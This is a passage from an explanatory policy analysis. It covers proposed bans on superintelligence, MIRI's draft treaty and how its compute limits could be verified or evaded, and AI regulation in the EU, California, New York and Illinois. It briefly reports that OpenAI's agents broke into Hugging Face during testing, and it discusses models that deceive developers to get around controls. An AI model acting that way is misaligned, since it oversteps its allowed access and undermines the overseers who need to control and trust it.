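An individual who commits the main offence could go to prison for life. A company could be fined up to £18 million or 10 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater, and courts would order the destruction of the model and related equipment. Penalties for the completed offence may be pointless, because the police could not enforce them if the superintelligence had neutralised them. The law has to deter people earlier, so it makes sense that the draft applies the same maximum penalties to automated AI research.

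Inspectors could enter business premises and test a system without letting the company observe the test. The home secretary could also issue an emergency direction to stop an activity for up to six months, and could renew it. The company need not have broken any rule, because dangerous capabilities might appear in a project that had followed every precaution. The draft would protect whistleblowers and create a scheme for reporting accidental breaches.

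Finally, the home secretary must seek an international agreement to prohibit superintelligence and must convene or co-convene a ministerial meeting on it in each half of the year. The bill depends heavily on this duty because a laboratory that does all its work abroad commits no offence under it. Without a treaty, the bill would cover only development in the United Kingdom and the use of foreign systems there.

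### The problem of definition

The American sponsors have already narrowed their definition once. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary that Sanders and Casar published on 3 September, covered any system that could "match or exceed" people at a wide variety of mental work, or could easily be adapted to do so. A system that matches people is human-level AI, which most researchers distinguish from superintelligence. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI released its Astra model on the day of the announcement, and that the company's president said it could be powerful enough to qualify as artificial general intelligence, a common term for AI about as capable as people. If he was right, the original definition probably covered a commercial product.

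By 23 September the sponsors' wording was "exceeds" human performance "across most domains". This excludes a system that only equals people, but doesn't specify which people a regulator should compare it with. A model tested in ten domains might beat the average adult in nine, the average professional in six and the best living expert in two. It would count as a superintelligence if compared with average adults or professionals, but not if compared with the best experts. The result also depends on how officials divide the domains, since splitting mathematics into five subjects would help a model that is good at mathematics to reach "most".

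A rival Senate bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, is narrower in one respect because its definition covers only systems that exhibit, or could easily be modified to exhibit, every characteristic on a list. That reduces the risk of banning an ordinary product by accident, but a system that lacked just one characteristic would escape the definition even if it was dangerous enough without it.

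ControlAI's definition focuses on the danger that motivates the ban rather than comparing AI with people. But it may also cover systems that fall short of superintelligence. The draft does not require the system to act on its own initiative, so a specialised hacking tool that let a hostile state blind the intelligence services might qualify. It is also very difficult to test whether a system meets the definition, because officials can check whether a model solves physics problems but cannot safely test whether it could defeat the army.

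Timing makes all of these definitions harder to apply, because developers cannot predict exactly what a model will be able to do before they train it. Suppose a company trains a model for 100 days, tests it every ten days, and the model crosses the legal threshold on day 73. The company would discover this on day 80 at the earliest, after unknowingly possessing an illegal system for a week. Even a model that passed every test could cross the threshold later, because developers can keep improving a model after its initial training. And if supporters of the ban are right that developers could not control such a system, testing it might itself be dangerous.

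Both bills therefore restrict precursors and use proxies, measurable things that tend to accompany the danger. Before training starts, an official can estimate the compute it will use from the planned number of chips and days. An inspector can look for automated research while it is happening. ControlAI's draft also makes recklessness easier to prove. If someone's work leads to a material improvement in a precursor skill, the court presumes there was a substantial risk of developing superintelligence. The prosecution must still show that the person failed to consider the risk properly, or went ahead where a reasonable person would have stopped.

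Proxies make the law easier to enforce, but they also make it broader. Suppose a British security firm is improving an AI agent that breaks into banks' networks, with the banks' permission, to find weaknesses. The same agent could break in without permission, so the firm is arguably improving a precursor skill. Under the draft, work designed to materially improve such a skill counts as facilitating superintelligence, which carries a maximum sentence of life imprisonment, and the firm's good purpose is no defence. General progress creates the same difficulty, because a model that gets better at programming will usually get better at hacking too. Under the draft, developers are also expected to identify and manage such spillovers.

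The American precursors can be equally broad. Almost any modern chatbot has some capacity to deceive humans, for example by writing a convincing fraudulent email. To enforce the deception clause sensibly, a regulator would have to decide how much of this capacity is too much, which brings back the problem the precursors were meant to avoid.

Supporters can defend the breadth as a safety margin. If nobody knows which level of capability is dangerous, a law that takes effect only at that level will sometimes come too late. This argument is reasonable, but with a large enough margin, the public is being asked to support a limit on improvements to the general-purpose AI that people use now, not only a ban on a technology that nobody yet has. Supporters then have to justify the loss of those improvements too. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, which campaigns for AI safeguards,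 praised the American sponsors for taking superintelligence seriously but declined to endorse the ban, and called for "a more measured approach".

### What would end each measure

The proposals also differ in how long they would last. A permanent ban stays until lawmakers repeal it, while a conditional ban specifies what must happen before it is lifted. A pause is meant to be temporary, though its end may depend on an event instead of a date. The open letter that popularised the idea of a pause in March 2023, also from the Future of Life Institute, asked laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months.

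| Measure | Type | What would end it |
|---|---|---|
| American bill's ban on superintelligence | Permanent ban | A new act of Congress |
| British draft's prohibition | Permanent ban | A new act of Parliament |
| Statement on Superintelligence | Conditional ban | Broad scientific consensus on safety and control, and strong public support |
| MIRI's draft treaty | Conditional ban | Development can proceed without the risks |
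| American bill's pause on advanced AI | Pause | The new department is fully staffed and has set safety rules |
| 2023 open letter | Pause | At least six months have passed |

The argument for a development ban supports a conditional ban better than a permanent one. Its premise is that nobody can control superintelligence now, so a convincing method of control would remove the reason for the ban. Supporters of a permanent ban can answer that legislators could repeal it if such a method were found, and that requiring a new law keeps the burden of proof on developers. They may also have reasons unrelated to control. Sanders, for instance, objects to a few companies deciding humanity's future, and a perfectly obedient superintelligence could make that problem worse.

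A weakness of conditional bans is that someone must decide when the condition is met. The Statement names no body to certify a scientific consensus. If 80 per cent of experts accepted a control method and 20 per cent thought it would fail, developers would probably call that a consensus and opponents would probably dispute it.

The condition for ending the American pause is clearer but less relevant, because the department could hire all its staff and publish its rules before anyone had learned how to control a more capable system. The president would also have considerable influence over the timing, since he would nominate the department's head. Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* reports that Trump told the United Nations in September that his administration would "only encourage superintelligence". If Congress passed the bill over his veto, he would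 have good reason to fill the posts quickly with people who would write lenient rules. A president who favoured the ban could extend the pause for years by leaving posts vacant.

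## Whether a development ban could be enforced worldwide

Because a national ban does not stop development abroad, the American and British bills would both require their governments to seek a treaty. MIRI has drafted a full treaty, with commentary on each article, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Its drafters estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both stopped but nobody restrained the rest of the world, the next developer might catch up in a couple of years.

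### How the draft treaty would work

The draft creates an Executive Council with two initial members, the United States and China, each with a veto. A technical body under the council sets the detailed rules and coordinates inspections.

The first control is a limit on training compute, which would make training above 10^24 FLOP illegal. For training between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, a developer would have to submit its code and data in advance, use only methods on an approved list, and wait for written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Nobody would check training below 10^22 FLOP. People could keep using existing models, but could not train them further with more than 10^23 FLOP. The upper limit is a tenth of the threshold in the American bill, and DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from 2024, took about three times as much compute as the treaty would allow. The drafters chose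 low limits because nobody knows how much compute is dangerous, and they describe their figures as guesses. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) repeats the figures unchanged.

To enforce the limits, inspectors need to know where the chips are. Any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s would have to be in a declared and monitored facility. (The H100 is an Nvidia AI chip, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025.) Each government would have 120 days to find and register the clusters on its territory, and would then update the register every 90 days. The threshold is 16 because a cluster of that size, running at half its peak speed, would take about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24.

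Clusters this small are hard to find. A site with 100,000 chips is visible from its size and power use, and the drafters think intelligence services could probably find one with 10,000. They are unsure about sites with 1,000 chips and expect those with fewer than 100 to be hard to find. By the same arithmetic, 1,000 hidden chips would reach the prohibited 10^24 FLOP in about 12 days. The drafters think smugglers have probably taken between 100,000 and a million H100s into China, so a register based on sales records could omit many chips from the start.

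A developer could also spread a large training run over several sites. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns that each site might not look suspicious, and that better methods of distributed training may make it difficult to exempt data centres with only a few hundred chips. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) raises the same problem and adds that inspectors would struggle to find well-concealed sites, such as underwater data centres. The draft treaty counts linked sites as one cluster, which would make this illegal but would not make it easier to detect.

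New chips are easier to track than old ones. Taiwan's TSMC makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced processors, the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of a machine needed to produce them, and two or three firms dominate the memory that AI chips use. Inspectors could follow each new chip from the factory to a registered data centre, although China is building its own supply chain. A register that covered 99 per cent of AI chips would still fail if the remaining 1 per cent could produce a superintelligence.

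Inspectors must also check what the registered chips are doing. Owners could still run existing models (inference) but could not train large new ones. Inspectors could measure power use, install cameras and rerun declared jobs to see if the results match. They could also limit the speed of the connections between chips, because training with 2025 methods needs much faster connections than inference. According to *Mechanisms to Verify*, a government that controls a data centre might still disguise one as the other. Chips that report reliably on their own use, even when a competent state tampers with them, are probably two to five years away. Until then, inspectors would have to be on site or the chips would have to stay off.

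Inference may also become dangerous. In August 2025, more than a year ago, the drafters judged that existing models were too weak for their use to substantially advance superintelligence. Once models can do much of AI research, a data centre that trains nothing could still help someone build a superintelligence, so inspectors would have to examine what its models were working on. Aaron Scher, one of the drafters, acknowledges in his talk *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* that benign AI activities are hard to distinguish from dangerous ones.

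If a member suspects a secret site, it can ask for a challenge inspection. The host must open the site within 24 hours of the council's decision, and no country has to accept more than 20 such inspections a year. But the council decides by consensus, so China or the United States could block an inspection on its own territory. This is probably the weakest step, because these are the two countries most able to cheat. The drafters rely on each side's intelligence services to detect violations when inspections are blocked, and on whistleblowers, to whom members would offer asylum. A veto would arouse suspicion, though a government might also use one to protect an unrelated military secret.

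Under the treaty, punishment starts with measures such as sanctions and visa bans. As a last resort, a member could sabotage, seize or bomb the hardware of any state trying to build superintelligence. The other members promise not to treat this as aggression, but states outside the treaty make no such promise, and a nuclear-armed member might retaliate despite having made it. The threat is believable against a small country without powerful allies, but much less so against China or the United States. Members can withdraw with 12 months' notice, provided they give up their large chip clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment. North Korea left the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and kept building bombs under sanctions, so a determined state might well keep its chips too.

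### Why the compute limit would have to keep falling

The compute needed for a given capability falls as researchers find better training methods. If methods become r times more efficient each year, a capability that requires C FLOP today will require C / r^t after t years.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimates this rate. It places 179 models on a single scale of capability, using 1,324 scores from 38 standard tests, then compares models of different sizes that share a training recipe to isolate the effect of compute. Multiplying compute by e (about 2.72) raised a model's score by 0.168 points. Better methods added 0.297 points a year among the leading models, so r = e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6. MIRI's drafters use a rate of 3, from earlier research.

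The table applies several rates to a capability that requires 10^25 FLOP today. The times are based on the 16 H100s running at half their peak speed, as in the draft.

| Efficiency gain per year | Compute needed after three years | Time on 16 H100s | Years until it needs only 10^22 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10^25 FLOP | 20 years | Never |
| 3 times | 3.7 × 10^23 FLOP | 9 months | 6.3 |
| 6 times | 4.6 × 10^22 FLOP | 34 days | 3.9 |
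| 50 times | 8 × 10^19 FLOP | 84 minutes | 1.8 |

At either of the middle rates, a training run that is ten times over the treaty's limit today would be under it within three years. Inspectors would still have to approve the run if somebody declared it, but at the rate of 6 times a year, the owner of a legal, unregistered cluster could finish it secretly in about a month.

The table includes the first and last rows because the estimate is very uncertain. Ho and colleagues had suitable data on only three families of models, all from Meta's Llama series, and their results range from no gain to 50 times a year. The newest family on its own implies a rate of about 20, which they distrust, while the other two imply 4 and 5. A different way of choosing the leading models gives 9, with a range from 3 to 40. They also assume that efficiency improves equally fast for small and large models, which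 they could not test. Planning around the last row would be a mistake, but relying on a treaty that works only if the first row is right would be risky.

The limits could be lowered in response. The head of the technical body could lower them immediately for 30 days, after which the council would have to agree. But if methods improve threefold each year, the limit of 16 chips would have to drop to about 5 after one year, to 2 after two years and below 1 after three. MIRI estimates that most consumer PCs have between a tenth and a third of the computing power of an H100, so the most powerful of these would exceed the limit after about three and a half years. The drafters doubt that anyone could monitor home computers and think it would be morally undesirable to try.

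The treaty would therefore restrict research on more efficient training, better AI chips, and training outside monitored sites. Most of the treaty's value over a long halt depends on this restriction. If it slowed efficiency gains from 3 times a year to a hypothetical 1.2 times, the compute needed to train a given capability would take 38 years to fall from 10^25 FLOP to 10^22, instead of 6.

The ban on research would also be one of the treaty's most intrusive parts. Nobody could fund, teach or publish prohibited research. American and Chinese officials could interview researchers, track their employment and place auditors in organisations that seemed risky. The drafters think this is feasible because the leading companies have only about 5,000 technical staff between them. American law provides a precedent. Since 1946 it has treated certain information about nuclear weapons as secret from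 the moment anyone produces it, though the Supreme Court has never ruled on whether this violates freedom of speech. Secrecy is also fragile. The transformer, the network design behind modern language models, alone reduced the necessary compute by a factor of about 7. A leak of one comparable discovery would be equivalent to almost eleven years of progress at the slower rate.

### When a rival would break the ban

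A treaty also fails if its most powerful members would rather break it. Suppose two rival states, A and B, have promised not to build superintelligence. The pairs of numbers below are invented. Each pair lists A's result first, and higher is better.

| What happens | AI is only a prize | Both expect a 10% chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Both keep the ban | 3, 3 | 3, 3 |
| A breaks it, B keeps it | 5, 0 | −5, −10 |
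| A keeps it, B breaks it | 0, 5 | −10, −5 |
| Both break it | 1, 1 | −9, −9 |

If AI is only a prize, A does better by breaking the ban whatever B does. A gets 5 instead of 3 if B complies, and 1 instead of 0 if B breaks it too. The same holds for B, so in this prisoner's dilemma both break the ban and get 1, when they could each have had 3 by complying.

Now suppose both governments believe that breaking the ban carries a 10 per cent chance of a catastrophe that would take 100 points from each of them. That subtracts 10 from every outcome in which somebody breaks the ban. If B complies, A now prefers to comply as well (3 against −5). But if A expects B to cheat, it still prefers to cheat (−9 against −10), because the danger exists anyway and cheating keeps A from falling behind. Fear of catastrophe therefore makes the ban stable only between states that have some trust in each other. A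 little trust is enough, since with these numbers A should comply if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that B will.

Both governments also have to fear catastrophe enough to comply. A state gains 2 points by cheating while the other complies, so a government that puts the chance of catastrophe below 2 per cent will cheat. If A puts the chance at 10 per cent and B at 1 per cent, B breaks the ban, and A, expecting this, breaks it too. MIRI calls the incentive to defect illusory, since everyone loses a race to superintelligence. That is right for governments that share its view of the risk, but MIRI also wrote that neither Washington nor Beijing was worried enough in mid-2025 to agree to a halt.

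Reliable detection can help where that belief is missing. Suppose again that AI is only a prize, but a state caught cheating has to stop and suffers penalties that leave it with −1. If the chance of getting caught is d, cheating against a state that complies is worth 5 − 6d on average, which is less than 3 once d exceeds one third. Without penalties, a state that got caught would simply return to 3, and cheating would still be worth more than complying unless detection was certain. Inspections therefore need to be backed by penalties, but the treaty's penalties are least credible against its two leading members.

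### What earlier bans achieved

MIRI's drafters cite many earlier treaties as precedents, but they sensibly caution that a precedent shows only that governments can adopt a measure, not that it will work for AI.

The most worrying precedent is the Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975 and has no inspection system. The Soviet Union helped to found it and then secretly expanded its own weapons programme, employing tens of thousands of people, many of them in a network of supposedly civilian laboratories called Biopreparat. In 1979 an accidental release of anthrax killed more than 60 people in Sverdlovsk, and the authorities blamed contaminated meat. Russia's president acknowledged the programme only in 1992. In AI research, as in biology, the same staff and equipment can serve permitted or forbidden purposes. The main difference is that leading AI models still need large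 data centres, which are harder to hide than fermenters, but this difference will shrink if algorithms keep improving.

Nuclear test bans have worked better because explosions are easier to detect. The 1963 treaty banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but allowed them underground, where they were hard to detect at the time. The superpowers moved their tests underground. A 1974 treaty limited underground tests to 150 kilotons. The comprehensive ban of 1996 never formally took effect, yet only North Korea openly tested a nuclear weapon between 1999 and 2025. A training run with 100,000 chips is a little like an atmospheric test, since outsiders can see the site and its power lines. The experience after 1963 suggests that if such runs were limited, developers would put more effort into what is harder to see, such as small clusters and better algorithms.

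The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is the most successful of these agreements. It has eliminated about 99 per cent of the ozone-depleting substances it controls, and every member of the United Nations has joined. A few companies made most of the chemicals, substitutes that worked about as well in refrigerators became available, rich countries helped pay for the change, and members restricted trade with outsiders. When emissions of one banned gas rose again in the 2010s, scientists detected the increase in air measurements and traced much of it to eastern China, and emissions then fell. The supply of AI chips is similarly concentrated, and MIRI's draft copies the trade restrictions. But a government that wants superintelligence for military advantage has no safe substitute for it.

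Human reproductive cloning is an example of restraint without much enforcement. Dozens of countries prohibit it, but the UN has only a non-binding declaration, and no one has produced a verified human clone since the birth of Dolly the sheep in 1996. Stigma among scientists probably helped, and MIRI's drafters hope for something similar, since most AI researchers want respectable jobs and do not want to break the law. However, few people want a clone, and a child born with severe defects would bring its maker no profit, whereas many companies and governments want more capable AI. Stigma can also fail to stop an individual. In 2018 a Chinese scientist, He Jiankui, announced the birth of twins whose genes he had edited despite rules against it, and he went to prison.

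Partial success would also be less useful for AI than it has been for nuclear weapons. The Non-Proliferation Treaty probably limited the number of nuclear states, but India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea all acquired weapons. The world has survived those failures, whereas if MIRI is right about superintelligence, it might not survive a single failure of an AI ban.

### The costs of a worldwide halt

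The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank in Washington, objects that a halt would delay AI's benefits. The drafters acknowledge this drawback, and think the halt might last for decades. They reply that people could keep using today's models, and that the treaty encourages specialised systems for purposes such as medicine and self-driving cars, and could permit them to exceed the compute limit. This would preserve part of the benefit, but how much depends on whether specialised systems can do what researchers expect from general ones. A system that designs drugs from molecular data would be allowed, but one that reads the whole medical literature and plans its own experiments might be too general.

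A second objection is that the treaty would concentrate power. Two governments would be able to veto the world's AI rules, and would oversee its large chip clusters and monitor its researchers. An authoritarian government could misuse the same tools against dissidents. The drafters answer that the present course is worse, because as few as one to ten people could end up controlling an obedient superintelligence, which might give them unrivalled power. This comparison is fair if somebody would be able to control the superintelligence. A critic who expects neither superintelligence nor a catastrophe would see only harm in the treaty's surveillance, and no benefit. The drafters suggest narrow powers and transparency as safeguards, but these depend on the governments that hold the powers.

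Progress might also resume suddenly when the halt ended. If the world's total computing power grew by 30 per cent a year during a ten-year halt, developers would have almost 14 times as much as before. If they could use it all at once, models might improve faster than safety researchers could test them. The draft reduces this risk by restricting research on better chips and allowing limits on chip production. Supporters can add that a coalition strong enough to maintain the halt could lift it in steps, for instance by tripling the compute limit once a year. This argument is convincing if the coalition chooses to end the halt. But if the halt ends because a major power withdraws or someone discovers a secret project, nobody will be able to insist on steps, and the race could restart with more hardware and less trust than there was before the halt.

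### Where talks between the United States and China stood in late 2026

The United States and China were discussing AI safety in late 2026, but not a halt to AI development. In September the White House announced that a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). China's foreign ministry confirmed the talks and a channel for communicating about AI incidents, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*. In November the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he also expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, as quoted by the Russian state outlet Sputnik in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026).

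Even the incident channel needs a lot of preparation. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the China specialist Paul Triolo explains that each government would first need rules requiring its own companies to report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on which ones to share. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thought the September results might already be close to the most that US-China relations would allow.

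When Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi called for coordination to keep AI under human control, while Trump said the United States opposed any "globalist regulation" of it, according to Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA*. The next day Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports. But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included this.

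MIRI also describes a gradual route to its treaty, which starts with joint declarations and communication channels and limits training only later. The 2026 talks resemble its early steps. Chips are a major obstacle to going further. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* describes how Washington tightened its restrictions on China's access to AI technology days before the Shenzhen meeting, and how Beijing threatened countermeasures. Under the draft treaty, members could normally buy AI chips from one another as long as inspectors tracked the chips. The United States would therefore have to lift many of the restrictions it was still tightening, and China would have to let American inspectors into its data centres.

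## How regulation is meant to reduce the risk

No government has agreed to halt AI development, but several already regulate it. A regulatory law has five parts, each of which depends on the one before. A trigger determines whom the law covers, a duty sets out what they must do, evidence shows whether they did it, someone checks that evidence, and a sanction follows a breach. In the formula introduced at the start, the trigger sets the law's reach, the duty largely determines its effect, and the other three parts determine compliance.

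### Who has to comply

The EU's AI Act sorts most AI systems into tiers by what people use them for. It prohibits the practices listed in Article 5 and permits high-risk uses under conditions. High-risk uses include ranking job applicants, scoring people's creditworthiness, deciding who gets public benefits and marking students' work. A lighter tier requires only transparency. For example, a company must make sure customers know when they are talking to a chatbot. Most other AI systems, such as spam filters, face no significant new duties.

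A list of high-risk uses is fairly easy to apply, because a company that sells software for ranking job applicants can check whether recruitment is on it. But a listed system does not count as high-risk if it poses no significant risk, for instance because it only converts applications into a standard format. The provider makes that judgment itself, so it has a reason to understate what its product does.

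The list also does not suit general-purpose models, since the same model might draft a poem or rank job applicants. The Act uses training compute for these models instead, and presumes that any model above 10^25 FLOP has "high-impact capabilities" and therefore poses a systemic risk. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that the threshold should capture the most advanced models, which only a handful of companies were developing at the time. According to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), the provider of a model above the threshold can argue that its actual capabilities present no systemic risk. According to the European Commission's *Article 51*, the Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, on its own initiative or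 after an alert from its scientific panel.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has a higher threshold of 10^26 operations. Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), both the original training and any later fine-tuning count toward it. The 10,000 hypothetical chips from the first section would need 116 days to reach that threshold. The law's main duties apply only to companies that also have annual revenue above $500 million. A start-up with $400 million in revenue and an equally powerful model would have to publish basic facts about it and report serious incidents, but would not have to write a safety plan. This spares small firms some paperwork, but lower revenue does not make a model safer. In the law's preamble, the legislature acknowledged that smaller companies' models may pose catastrophic risks in future.

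According to a passage in the AI Act's preamble cited by Pinsent Masons, training takes so much planning that providers should know in advance when they will cross the compute threshold. But a fixed threshold goes out of date, as do the limits in MIRI's draft treaty. If efficiency triples each year, as MIRI assumes, a capability that takes 2 × 10^26 operations today would fall below California's threshold in less than eight months.

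The laws differ in how quickly officials can update them. The AI Act's preamble, which Mishcon de Reya reproduces, calls for adjusting the threshold over time and supplementing it with tests of capability. The Commission can change the threshold without a new act of Parliament. From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend updates every year, but only the legislature can adopt them.

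The European trigger has a further gap. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* explains that the Act excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. An unreleased product cannot mislead a customer, but loss of control could begin inside the company, so the exclusion makes much less sense for that risk than for consumer protection. OpenAI's agents, for example, broke into Hugging Face during the company's own testing. California's law is stronger here, because it also requires large developers to manage the risks of using their models internally and to send the state a summary of their assessments, normally every three months.

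### What they have to do

For high-risk uses, the AI Act requires providers to look for foreseeable harms, check their data, keep logs, build in human oversight and make the system accurate and secure. The EU has postponed these duties for the listed uses until December 2027. If a lender's old records come from loan officers who avoided lending in one neighbourhood, a model trained on those records will probably reproduce the pattern. The data check should reveal it before the system goes on sale, and if the check fails, the logs should let an investigator find it afterwards.

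Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk must test them, including by attacking them as a malicious user would. They must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. Anyone who steals a model's weights can remove its safeguards and run it without supervision.

SB 53 relies on frontier AI frameworks, which large developers must publish, follow and review every year. A framework must explain how the company decides whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, what it does in response, how it secures unreleased model weights and how it uses outside evaluators. For example, a company might promise not to release a model that can guide a novice through making a nerve agent until its filters block 99.9 per cent of test requests.

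The developer chooses both the danger level and the remedy. The law does not set the 99.9 per cent or any other safety standard, but it does require the developer to follow its own framework. A company can therefore reduce its legal risk by promising less. Publication discourages this somewhat, because journalists and customers can compare frameworks, and a company that materially weakens its framework must publish a justification within 30 days. Supporters can also argue that nobody yet knows the right numbers, so a statute that fixed them would probably fix the wrong ones.

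Developers must also report "critical safety incidents" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to a suitable authority within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The law defines these incidents narrowly. Loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. Other harm counts if it results from a catastrophic risk, defined as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or doing more than $1 billion of damage in a single incident.

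The Hugging Face break-in would probably not meet either test, since nobody has reported injuries or losses on that scale. A developer must also report a model that deceives it to get around its controls, if this happens outside a test meant to provoke such deception and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. Lawyers could argue about whether the agents' behaviour fits. A company might therefore lawfully keep quiet about an incident like this one, which is a serious weakness because a reporting system should give early warning.

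### Who checks, and what a breach costs

Companies have little reason to volunteer evidence against themselves. SB 53 therefore forbids them from retaliating against employees who work on these risks and report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law. It also forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk. But the law lets companies redact trade secrets and security details, so a truthful report can still leave out a lot.

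Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand documents from providers of general-purpose models, test the models itself or through experts, and require a provider to restrict a model or take it off the market. California has no equivalent routine inspection. An earlier draft of SB 53 required annual outside audits, starting in 2030 to give a young auditing industry time to grow, according to the California State Assembly's *SB 53* analysis. The final law does not require audits. Amendments also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to an analysis by the California Legislature.

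New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that the governor signed the final version in March 2026. Its triggers and frameworks are largely the same as California's, but the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) shortens the ordinary reporting deadline to 72 hours and creates an office within the Department of Financial Services to run the system. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* adds that developers' fees will fund the office and that it may write further reporting rules. A permanent staff with its own budget could matter more than the shorter deadline, because someone has to be able to understand the reports.

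Illinois has gone further by requiring large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes this as a move from relying on companies' own accounts towards verification. The engrossed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* gives auditors access to the unredacted documents and prohibits both financial ties between auditor and developer and payment that depends on the result. The developer must publish the report with appropriate redactions.

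These rules remove the most obvious conflicts of interest, but the developer still chooses and pays the auditor, who may want the job again next year. Before 2008, credit rating agencies had a similar relationship with the banks whose mortgage securities they rated too generously. The audit also mainly checks whether the company followed the law and its own framework, so a company with a weak framework could pass an honest audit.

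| Law | Deadline for reporting a serious incident | Outside check | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, models with systemic risk | Without undue delay | Commission can demand documents and test models | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California SB 53 | 15 days | No routine audit | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | 72 hours | State office reviews reports | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
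| Illinois Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act | 72 hours | Annual independent audit from 2028 | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

(The New York penalties come from BillTrack50's summary of the amending bill. All three states also have a 24-hour deadline for incidents that put people in imminent danger.)

Suppose a company with a turnover of $10 billion could save $20 million by skipping some safety tests that it promised in its framework. A single $1 million fine would not make the tests worth doing, even if the company were certain to pay it. The maximum European fine for the same company is $300 million, so the tests would be worth doing if it saw more than a one-in-fifteen chance of paying that much. A public lawsuit over safety might also frighten customers and investors, perhaps more than the fine itself would, but the American state laws depend heavily on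 that reaction.

State AI laws also depend on federal policy. Levi and colleagues report that Illinois passed its law despite strong opposition from the Trump administration to state regulation of AI developers. SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it. In July 2026 Representative Jay Obernolte drafted a federal alternative, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), to oversee the development and deployment of frontier models.

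### Approval before release

Under SB 53, a large developer can release a model without official approval once it has published the required documents. Under an approval system, the developer submits the model and its evidence, officials test it, and the model stays off the market until they are satisfied. Most countries regulate medicines this way.

The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, a Senate bill by the Republican Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal, would force the most powerful developers to submit their models for government testing before they reach the market, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. The bill would cover systems trained with more than 10^26 operations. The Department of Energy would run the tests, including attacks by specialists as skilled as sophisticated criminals or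 spies, and could demand a system's code, training data and weights. A developer that released a system without taking part would pay at least $1 million a day.

However, the bill makes testing compulsory without requiring a model to pass, so a developer that cooperated fully could release one that had failed every test. The bill leaves approval for later, giving the energy secretary 360 days to recommend a permanent system, including standards and licensing requirements. The Sanders-Casar bill comes closer to requiring approval, since companies would need the new department's consent before public release.

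Hawley and Blumenthal may have had good reason to wait before requiring approval. Their bill defines a loss-of-control scenario so broadly that it includes any system that "deviates from rules established by human designers", which nearly every chatbot does at some point. This definition is harmless in a programme that collects data, but if it were a ground for refusing approval, it would keep almost every AI system off the market.

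Even a good test will miss some dangerous models and flag some safe ones. Suppose officials review 500 models over several years, and 10 of them are dangerous. Their test identifies 80 per cent of the dangerous models and wrongly flags 10 per cent of the safe ones. They would stop 8 dangerous models and 49 safe ones, and approve 2 dangerous ones. If the danger is that a model helps fraudsters write better emails, this system is useful, although delaying 49 safe models is a serious drawback. But 2 approvals are far too many if a dangerous model could escape human control permanently. Approval before release also comes too late for a model that escapes during testing, unless the developer also needs permission to train it or use it internally.

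### Liability and compulsory insurance

Liability makes a developer pay for harm after it happens. Officials do not need to know which precautions work, because a company that expects to pay for accidents has a reason to find out. The European Union already applies this approach to defective products, and its revised rules treat software, including AI, as a product if it goes on the market after 9 December 2026.

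Liability works much less well when a company could cause more damage than it could pay for. Suppose a developer has $10 billion in assets and a 1 per cent chance each year of causing an accident that does $100 billion of damage. A safety measure would halve that chance at a cost of $300 million a year. It would prevent $500 million of damage a year on average (0.5 per cent of $100 billion), so it would be worth the cost to society. But the company can lose at most $10 billion, so the measure would save it only $50 million a year on average, and a company that cares only about money would not buy it.

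In general, such a company buys a safety measure only if

cost < reduction in probability × the smaller of the damage and its assets

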